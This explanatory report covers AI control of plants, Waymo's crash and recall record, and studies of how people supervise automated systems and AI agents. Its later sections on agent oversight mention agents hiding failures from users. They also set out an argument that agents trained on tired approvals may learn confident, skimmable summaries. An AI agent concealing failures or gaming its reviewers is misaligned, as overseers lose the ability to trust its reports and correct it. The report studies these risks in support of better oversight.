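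Honeywell's chief of process automation said that the product "brings autonomous control rooms into production". The customer, the petrochemical company Borouge, was more cautious. It had tried the system in a live plant at Ruwais in the United Arab Emirates, and planned to "further demonstrate" its potential before deciding how widely to use it. *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026), Borouge's January announcement, lists potential gains of up to 20% higher efficiency, 20% less downtime and up to 15% lower operating costs, but doesn't report that the plant achieved them.

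Honeywell also expects the platform to let each operator take on more responsibility and to help less experienced staff run plants. This may be appealing as older operators retire, but it weakens the human backup, because an inexperienced operator who can run the plant only with the AI's help can do little when the AI fails.

### What security agencies recommend

The most detailed official advice on such systems is the voluntary *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight partner agencies. The agencies advise owners to consider first whether an established technology would do the job, and to test AI away from the live plant before using it there. They also advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can get worse before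 operators notice them.

CISA and its partners are especially wary of language models, which can make up plausible but false information. They write that these models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in plants. Joo and Kim's experiment could probably meet this standard, since their agents chose setpoints while separate software and the plant's own safety rules set the limits.

Google and ENEOS designed their systems years before this guidance, and they follow some parts of it more closely than others:

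| Advice | Google's data centers | ENEOS's column |
|---|---|---|
| Test away from the live plant first | Began by giving advice in a live data center | Simulator, then six months of advice |
| Limit control without a human in the loop | AI acts alone within narrowed limits | AI acts alone on two valves |
| Be able to return to ordinary control | Rule-based program takes over | Operators can return to conventional control |
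| Keep permanent outside connections out of the plant | Commands arrive from remote servers | AI works through the plant's control system |

Both companies now let the AI act without approval, the practice for which the guidance urges the most caution. The guidance advises limiting this practice but does not forbid it, and both companies introduced direct control only after people had spent time reviewing the AI's advice. A permanent approval requirement would have kept the manual work that Google's operators complained about and that ENEOS wanted to remove.

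The conflict over connections is harder to resolve. CISA prefers designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI, which has no permanent way in, because an attacker could use it too. This works for an AI that gives advice, because an operator can enter the recommended settings into the control system. An AI that controls equipment from remote servers needs a way to send commands back. Google's local check limits what an attacker could do with this connection, but the connection remains. Running the AI on a computer inside the plant could avoid the problem, and Yokogawa began offering its AI for on-site controllers in 2023.

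Under the guidance, the fallback can be either conventional automation or manual operation, but these aren't equally dependable. Google's rules will work just as well after five years without use if someone keeps them up to date. At the ENEOS column, an operator used to adjust two valves every 15 minutes. After four years of AI control, some of the operators may have had little recent practice. CISA warns about this kind of skill loss and recommends training staff to prevent it.

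### How far to trust the savings

Most of these figures come from companies that are selling a product or defending a project, but academic trials are often weak too. In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, independent researchers Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 104 papers on advanced control of heating and cooling in real buildings, and judged that 71% used methods that could give unreliable results. They recommend testing for at least a week, and ideally a month or more, and comparing the results with measurements from the same building.

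Among the trials judged reliable, the average cost saving was 13% in commercial buildings and 16% in homes. This is close to what Luo and colleagues found, and well below Google's 30% or 40%. But only 16 of the 104 papers tested reinforcement learning. Most tested model predictive control, so the averages mostly reflect that method.

One common mistake is to count the savings in the part of a building the AI controls and ignore the rest. If the AI lets one room get colder in winter, heat flows in from the rooms next door, and their heaters have to replace it. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, work out the size of the error. With slowly changing energy prices and one controlled zone next to one ordinary zone, it is

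e = α₁₂/α₁₀

Here e is the overestimate divided by the true saving, α₁₂ is how easily heat passes between the two zones, and α₁₀ is how easily it passes between the controlled zone and the outdoors. In their simulated example, the controlled zone appeared to save $1.83 over five days, but heating the other zone cost $1.21 more, so the building saved $0.62, about a third of the apparent amount. For a room with no outside walls, α₁₀ is zero and none of the apparent saving is real. Of the 80 papers on commercial buildings in the 2025 review, 46 controlled only part of a building, and none of those explicitly corrected for this overestimate.

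Companies also choose where to try AI and which results to announce. ENEOS looked for a process with clear goals and useful data that still needed frequent manual work. This is a sensible way to choose a first project, but the results are weak evidence of how well AI would control other processes. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026), based on a real deployment at a research factory, predicts additional technical, organizational and economic obstacles in working plants.

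A company has little reason to announce a failed trial. Suppose ten plants try an AI controller, and their results are evenly spread between a 10% increase in energy use and a 35% saving. The average saving is 12.5%, but if only the five best plants announce their results, the published average is 25%. Nobody knows how many real trials have failed, so the real published figures can't be corrected for the missing results.

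Even an accurately measured saving doesn't show that a controller is worth buying. Luo and colleagues spent a lot of time cleaning data, rewriting limits and building tests with experts who knew the equipment, and some of this work has to be repeated at each new site. Only 13 of the 104 papers that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed reported the costs of installing, running and maintaining such a system or discussed the difficulties involved.

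## Driverless cars and the count of crashes

Driverless cars are the best-measured case of AI controlling something dangerous. Researchers can measure both the benefit and the harm by counting injuries, and they can compare the cars with human drivers on the same streets. Since 2021, US regulators have also required companies to report crashes involving their automated cars.

Most of the good evidence about driverless cars is about Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet. Calculating a crash rate requires mileage as well as a count of crashes, and no national rule makes companies publish their mileage. Waymo does so voluntarily. When Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared driverless cars with human drivers in *Rise of the machines*, they could calculate rates only for Waymo. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), Tesla redacts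 the descriptions in its crash reports, and China's government releases no crash data.

### Waymo's figures and the human baseline

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. It also reports 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. These figures include crashes that were entirely the other driver's fault.

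The reduction varies with the type of crash:

| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

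Waymo did this analysis itself, but it uses methods that its researchers published in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. It builds the human baseline in four steps:

1. It takes police-reported crashes and total miles driven from state records for the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways.
2. It counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. The average crash in police records involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed cars with the number of human crashes would make Waymo look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.
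3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes.
4. It raises the human figure for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them never reach the police.

Without the fourth step, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Some correction is fair because Waymo has to report even minor injuries, but the 32% figure is a national estimate and may not fit these cities.

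The baseline doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. It also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Including them is right for estimating the effect of replacing average driving with Waymo, but a Waymo ride may replace one with a sober professional driver.

A 2026 report from Hunter College and the group Open Plans concluded that Waymo's rate of serious crashes was 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. Miller (2026) rejects this claim in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, pointing out that a third of the statistical case came from one crash in San Francisco, in which a Tesla going 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light and one of those cars bumped an empty Waymo. Serious crashes are so rare that a single one can change the result. The comparison is still worth making, but Waymo says that nobody has published the data needed to compare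 it properly with taxi or ride-hail drivers.

### What outsiders found

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. To account for unreported crashes, they read the companies' description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met this standard.

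On this measure, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure was based on just two crashes.

Two different methods gave almost the same figure for injuries, so Waymo's result probably doesn't come from its correction for unreported crashes. But Teoh and colleagues still relied on Waymo's mileage and on descriptions that the companies wrote. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with such descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but a language model that read only the descriptions classified 7 of them that way.

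When Jang used the points of contact instead, the driverless cars still did well. In the more serious rear-end crashes, they ran into the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times another vehicle ran into them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

Driverless cars also often have nobody inside to injure, which complicates the comparison. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty Waymo. Jang estimates that, across all the companies, empty cars explain about 42% of the gap in how often a crash causes an injury. However, they can't explain why Waymo has fewer crashes. Waymo also makes what seems a good point, that airbags go off whether or not the car is empty, and crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as injury crashes.

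Understanding AI's review of 78 later Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag suggests why rear-end crashes fell least. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The review found only one case where a moving Waymo hit someone and might share the blame, involving a child near a school. Waymo's other possible mistakes mostly came from too much caution, such as stopping in a bad place.

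### What the miles can show about deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough to detect a difference. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the US rate at the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles.

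Waymo had driven almost exactly 275 million miles by June 2026, but its cars had been in two fatal crashes. One was the crash in San Francisco, and the other was in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo. According to Understanding AI, the collision threw him into the path of another car, and he died in the hospital. The Waymo did not hit anyone in either crash, but a comparison that ignores fault has to count both. With two deaths, the distance in RAND's calculation rises from 275 million to about 578 million miles.

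Data from Teoh and colleagues allow a rough comparison that fits Waymo's driving better. Away from freeways, human drivers in the areas they studied were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would be in about six over the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo had at least two. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so Waymo's cars are probably less likely to be in a fatal crash, but the evidence falls just short of the usual 95% standard. One more fatal crash would raise that probability from 6% to 15%.

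Simulation offers some indirect evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because humans caused all of these crashes, the test can't reveal fatal mistakes that only software would make.

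The 271 million miles also come from many versions of the software. Waymo combines them because each version alone has too few miles. This is a sensible way to measure the fleet's overall effect, but miles driven in 2023 are weak evidence about a fault that an update introduced last week.

### The closed freeway lanes

None of Waymo's crash comparisons cover freeways, where its cars had the most trouble in 2026. In April and May, they drove into freeway sections closed for construction at least 13 times, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco, according to The American Bazaar (2026). The software sometimes failed to detect the closure signs or gave priority to avoiding other hazards. In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems because they might enter a closed zone "and continue driving at speed", in the words of the federal recall record. It began updating the software on June 16, according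 to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026).

Waymo's cars had eight more incidents with closed lanes between October 1 and November 6. The company released another update on November 6, but *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that three days later, three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. That week, another Waymo appeared to try to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic.

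California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, calling its driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the bar will stay in place until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere else. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that only five of its 13 service areas had offered them.

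On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls that appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police were directing traffic by hand. Waymo had already fixed the second problem with a software update. At the end of the month it was still working on a fix for the first, and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

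Waymo says that the 11 incidents in the fall caused no collisions or injuries, so they would add nothing to an injury count, even one that included freeways. A car could drive past road workers at speed many times before the danger showed up in crash statistics.

California has limited where the cars can operate, barring them from the roads where they kept making the same dangerous mistake but still allowing them on the city streets where their record is good. This seems reasonable after two software updates failed to fix the problem, although nobody knows how likely a fatal crash was.

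### One fault in thousands of cars

When a human driver misreads a row of cones, the next driver usually reads it correctly. But Waymo's cars run largely the same software, so a situation that confuses one is likely to confuse the others. On November 9, for example, three of them entered the same closure.

A single software fault can affect thousands of driverless cars. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo later recalled 3,791 driving systems because the software might slow down for standing water on a faster road and then drive into it, according to the federal road safety regulator (NHTSA, 2026).

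Shared software also makes faults easier to fix. In late 2025, Waymo found that its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. All the affected cars had new software by the time Waymo filed the recall, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). No regulator could correct a bad habit in thousands of human drivers that quickly. But an update can also fail in every car, as the November 6 update did, or introduce a new fault.

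Waymo calculates the margins of error for its crash statistics with a Poisson model, which treats crashes as independent events. That works well for ordinary collisions, where another driver makes a mistake. But the model doesn't allow for a fault that causes many crashes on one day, so the uncertainty about future crashes is larger than the published margins.

In early April 2026, driverless cars from the Apollo Go service appeared to shut down all over Wuhan, China, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Apollo Go had reported more than 118 million driverless miles by February, but even a low average crash rate over those miles would have been little help in predicting the shutdown.

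### Whether to wait for safer cars

RAND also studied how safe driverless cars should be before regulators allow them. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared releasing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They tried many combinations of assumptions about how quickly people adopt the cars and how quickly the cars improve. In the long run, early release saved more lives in every combination, and in some the difference was more than half a million. Waymo cites this study to explain why it doesn't wait for perfect technology.

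The argument depends heavily on the cars getting better after release. Suppose human drivers cause 40,000 deaths a year and driverless cars take over a tenth of the driving. Cars that are 10% safer would save 400 lives a year. If regulators wait ten years for cars that are 80% safer, 4,000 more people die during the wait, and the safer cars then save 3,200 lives a year. If the early cars would also have become 80% safer by then, waiting gains nothing. If they would have stayed at 10%, waiting saves more lives in total within two years of the safer cars' release.

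So anyone who wants to wait has to explain why early release would slow later improvement. One possible reason is loss of public trust. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes damaged public confidence and shut down whole programs. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car from Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor, dragged a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. An early release could lead to more deaths than it prevents if it results in a crash that stops development for ten years.

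It also matters who bears the risk. A 10% drop in total deaths could include more deaths among cyclists or road workers, who never agreed to the experiment and may never ride in the cars. This objection is weaker on city streets than it was in 2017, because Waymo's injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists have all fallen by more than 80%. It is stronger on freeways, because construction workers were most exposed to the closed-lane incidents.

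RAND's two reports are also hard to apply together. Regulators would need evidence that cars are 10% safer than human drivers before releasing them on that basis, and showing a 10% reduction in deaths would take roughly 25 billion miles of driving. They would have to rely instead on injury data, simulations and the company's own safety assessment. Waymo's measured reduction in injuries on city streets is large enough that its case there doesn't depend on such a small margin, but it has no comparable figures for freeways.

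### Help from people who aren't driving

When a Waymo car meets something unusual, such as a blocked street, it can send a request to a member of staff, who helps it interpret the scene. This is called remote assistance, and the software still does the steering and braking. In remote driving, a person at a distance operates the controls. Federal crash data don't distinguish between the two, and Teoh and colleagues want regulators to record them separately.

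In Feng and colleagues' terms, the car treats the remote worker as a consultant when it asks for help, and drives without anyone's approval the rest of the time. This lets Waymo use human judgment without paying someone to watch every car, and the company says this is part of why it could expand safely. But like the agent in the Oversight Game, the car has to recognize when it needs help, and it won't ask about a closed lane it doesn't detect.

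Remote staff are also too slow to approve the car's braking or correct a sudden mistake. They can help most when the car can stop and wait, which is fairly safe on a quiet street but dangerous on a freeway.

In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. The car stopped in the right lane because there was no shoulder, and sat there for more than two minutes. Then an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. A remote worker might have had time to see that the car was in trouble, but would still have needed a safe way to get it moving.

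Stopping can also be the wrong choice after a crash. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, and the car ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted the car off. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its cars less likely to move after a collision because of the Cruise accident, where moving made things worse. A person at the scene could probably have told the two cases apart.

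When a car makes decisions too fast for anyone to review, most human oversight has to happen before or after the drive. Engineers test each software version before release, and regulators investigate incidents and decide which roads the cars may use. A partly automated car, by contrast, needs a driver who watches the road the whole time. Under rules California adopted in April 2026, emergency officials can also require a company to direct its cars out of an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. This can keep cars away from a fire or a crime scene, but a car going 65 mph travels more than two miles in two minutes.

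## Studies of people supervising automated systems

Many designs rely on a person to catch the machine's errors. The earlier calculations of when an agent should ask before acting assumed that a reviewer catches 60% of errors. Experiments suggest that the real share can be much lower. The share depends on how obvious the errors are, how long people have been watching and whether they could still do the job themselves.

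### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about process plants and aircraft, is the classic account of the problem. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand well enough and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of the remaining tasks. The operator must also take over when the automation fails, which requires more skill than normal operation because by then something is usually wrong with the process.

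Operators' skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of only watching a screen, the experienced operator may overshoot too.

Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly from an automated system doesn't have that time.

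Experiments from the mid-20th century showed that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. In Vyas and colleagues' simulated reactor, a technician watching only the temperature would have seen little wrong until the cooling valve was fully open.

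Bainbridge recommended that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practice on a simulator if that is impossible. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. One such system is the AI that has controlled the ENEOS distillation column for more than four years.

Her paper reports no experiment of its own, and technology has changed since 1983. A review three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that machines had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

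### Losses when the automation fails

A 2014 meta-analysis tested part of this argument by pooling 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For example, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes an alarm that names the problem as a higher degree of automation than a general alarm, and a system that also advises what to do as higher still.

The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and measured how closely that ranking matched the ranking of results. A correlation of 1 means that performance always improved as automation increased, and −1 means that it always got worse.

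| | All experiments with data | Experiments that crossed from analyzing to choosing actions |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | +0.68 |
| Performance when people had to take over | −0.34 | −0.90 |

People performed better with more automation while it worked, but worse when it failed. The losses were largest when the machine went from analyzing information to choosing the action, which in the cooling plant means going from forecasting the building's load to picking the setpoint. This is probably because people who choose actions themselves stay aware of what the system is doing. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots who kept the final decision to release a weapon responded faster in a monitoring task than pilots under full automation.

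The correlation of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. In six experiments the automation went as far as choosing actions, but only two of those measured how well people took over. The correlations also use ranks, so they show which condition was worse but not by how much.

Jamieson and Skraaning object in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that most participants were students doing laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else. More automation improved routine performance in one of those four, worsened it in another and made no difference in the other two. In their own study of licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator, more automation had no effect on performance and improved the operators' awareness of the situation.

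This is a good reason not to apply the correlations directly to a control room. But little can be learned from it about the losses when automation fails, because the evidence on failures is mostly missing for professionals. Only one of the experiments Jamieson and Skraaning list, a study of air traffic controllers, has a result for taking over, and it found no effect.

### Drivers taking back control

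In driving simulator studies, people typically need two or three seconds to take the wheel or brake when an automated car warns them to take over, and some need much longer. At 65 mph, a car travels about 286 feet in three seconds. Drivers who have taken the wheel may still not understand what is going on.

Drivers' awareness of the situation depends heavily on what they do while the car drives. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, compared adaptive cruise control, which only keeps a car's speed and distance, with highly automated driving, in which the car does most of the driving. With both, drivers who were busy with something else were less aware of the situation than drivers of ordinary cars. Highly automated driving gives drivers more opportunity to do other things, because a driver using cruise control still has to watch the road. The findings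 for partial automation are less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found an unhealthy level of mental workload while others found about the same level as in manual driving.

Reaction times also apply only when the car gives a warning. If the software misses a closed lane, as Waymo's sometimes did, a driver would have to notice the cones without help.

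### People reviewing agents' work

Owners of AI agents already rely heavily on human review. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate results and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people review a coding agent's work. The researchers gave 36 people with basic or better Python skills a coding agent and six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On two others, it failed an automatic check, and a comment explained the problem. On the remaining two, it passed the check but contained a hidden defect. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

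Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In one task, the program was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the example in the instructions might not.

The failures happened at several points:

| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
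|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

Most participants who missed a defect had made some effort to check, but they hadn't tested the right thing. In five tasks, they saw the evidence and misread it. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived. Time spent was a better sign than confidence of whether they had fixed the defect, since they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on the others.

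Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants fixed 28% of the defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three programs had performed, though practice may explain some of the improvement.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed a hidden defect 12 times out of 24 when it came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 time out of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second result comes from only six people, so it needs repeating.

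In the earlier example of an action worth $50, asking a reviewer who caught 60% of errors was the best option when an error cost between $833 and $11,125. If the reviewer catches 39%, that range shrinks to between about $1,270 and $7,350. Some of the less costly errors are no longer worth a review, and the action becomes too risky to take, even with a review, at a lower error cost than before.

Participants fixed between 8% and 75% of the defects, depending on the task. Dissanayake and colleagues designed these defects to be hard to see, and participants readily noticed the visible ones. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes, so people might check more carefully at work. But two thirds of the agent's programs were wrong, which gave participants far more reason for suspicion than a good agent would.

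#### A better display

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 people, of whether better information helps people supervise an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants used the agent's existing display, which lists every step. When the task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. Another participant wanted a pizza and ended up with garlic puffs and fries in the order. The log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed two.

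The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. In the last study, participants judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, using the old display for four and the new one for the other four. Their accuracy was 73% with the old display and 77% with the new one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the whole gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers.

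The new display did save time when people correctly identified a wrong answer, which took them 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident (4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6). This may be because the display put a green check mark beside each requirement that the agent had supposedly met, even when the agent was mistaken. With 12 participants these differences are uncertain, but the study gives no evidence that clearer presentation alone makes people much better at finding errors.

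Choosing a different agent may reduce the review burden more, even if the two agents are almost equally accurate. Wang and colleagues describe a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

### How many approvals one person can give

Asking for approval more often can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests with one who gets hundreds. The first can read each request carefully, but the second has clicked "approve" on so many harmless actions that a malicious one is likely to get through.

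In an invented example, an agent takes 300 actions a day, and a few are dangerous. A reviewer who has to check all 300 gets tired and catches 30% of the dangerous ones. Suppose instead that software flags the 20 most suspicious actions, which include 80% of the dangerous ones, and a fresh reviewer catches 70% of those. The reviewer then stops 56% of the dangerous actions, nearly twice as many, while checking a fifteenth as many actions. The advantage disappears if the software misses too many dangerous actions, because nobody checks the other 280.

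The timing and content of an approval request also matter. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a person who approves an overall plan can't catch a wrong value in one of the commands that carry it out. If the agent asks only after an irreversible action, the paper calls this "notification rather than control". *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) makes the same point about a reviewer who receives the wrong evidence.

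*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* suggests that people are most useful when a decision is important or something unusual happens. This seems right, but it doesn't settle how unusual an event has to be before a person should step in, particularly when one operator supervises many agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that off-switches and rollbacks may not work for agents that take irreversible actions, and that even effective oversight can cost enough to remove the reason for using an autonomous agent.

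### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further than Bainbridge and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who supervise agents lose the attention, judgment and skill that supervision needs. An agent's users have to pursue their own goal while following a long stream of actions and judging whether each one is safe, and the agent works faster than they can read.

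It is a position paper with no new experiment, and its claims rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| People lose the skills to do the job themselves | Older automation, plus studies of chatbots and other AI tools |
| People stop reading what they approve | Older automation and decision aids, plus users' own accounts of coding agents |
| Developers trust an agent's plan and passing tests too readily | Research on developers using agents |
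| Agents can hide failures from their users | Tests of agents |
| Training on careless approvals makes agents harder to oversee | An argument, supported by studies of chatbots that flatter their users |

The last claim is the most worrying. If developers train an agent on user approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. The argument is plausible, but no study in the review has shown this whole process in agents.

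The central claim, that supervising agents erodes a person's ability, also hasn't been tested directly. A direct test would need to follow the same people for months and compare them with similar people who didn't supervise agents. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, frequent users of agents were neither better nor worse at finding defects, but a comparison of 36 people at one point in time can't settle the question. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks, and that studies of real workplaces have only begun.

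#### The proposed changes

Mitchell and colleagues propose six kinds of change:

- Reviewers do some thinking before they approve. For example, they write down their own decision before they see the agent's.
- The agent acts freely within fixed bounds and presents related changes together, while software checks whatever needs no judgment.
- The organization monitors the quality of reviews. It can watch for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant, or plant known errors and see who finds them.
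- Reviewers regularly do the underlying job without AI, and learn what kinds of errors to expect.
- Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks.
- The organization picks reviewers who know the subject and gain nothing from approving, and doesn't reward them for speed.

Some of these measures have indirect support. More skilled programmers found more defects, which is a reason to keep people in practice. Participants improved after they saw their results, which suggests that planted errors could help if reviewers find out afterwards what they missed. But if one correct task is enough to undo the effect of a visible failure, an organization might have to plant errors very often. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the computer.

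The changes have other drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse, and that people may dislike systems that make them think harder. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) warn in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that training, procedures and redesign can worsen the problems they are supposed to solve. Nobody has yet tested the six changes together on people supervising agents.

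Mitchell and colleagues dispute the claim that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions and relies on the user to authorize them. They also doubt that better explanations are enough, because an explanation can increase trust in a wrong answer. The green check marks in the browser study may be an example.

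### When the person is too slow

A human supervisor sometimes makes things worse. Bainbridge wrote that failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't build one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process.

A fighter pilot can black out in a hard turn, or concentrate on a target and fail to notice the ground. In 2014, the US Air Force began equipping its F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up without the pilot's approval, because an unconscious pilot couldn't give it. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

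Its designers had three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. The system therefore waits until an alert pilot would already have pulled up, and the pilot can override it. Collision avoidance comes third because pilots switch off a system that keeps interrupting them, which leaves them without its protection.

This example supports a narrow kind of autonomy. The system has one job, a clear test for when to act and one maneuver that is nearly always right in that situation. A language-model agent with access to a company's database has none of these. Automatic action can also cause accidents when its inputs are wrong, as happened in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, when flight-control software acted on faulty sensor readings.

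### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design the AI systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. According to a summary by Mitchell and colleagues, those people must be able to monitor for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong), interpret the system's outputs, and intervene in or override its actions.

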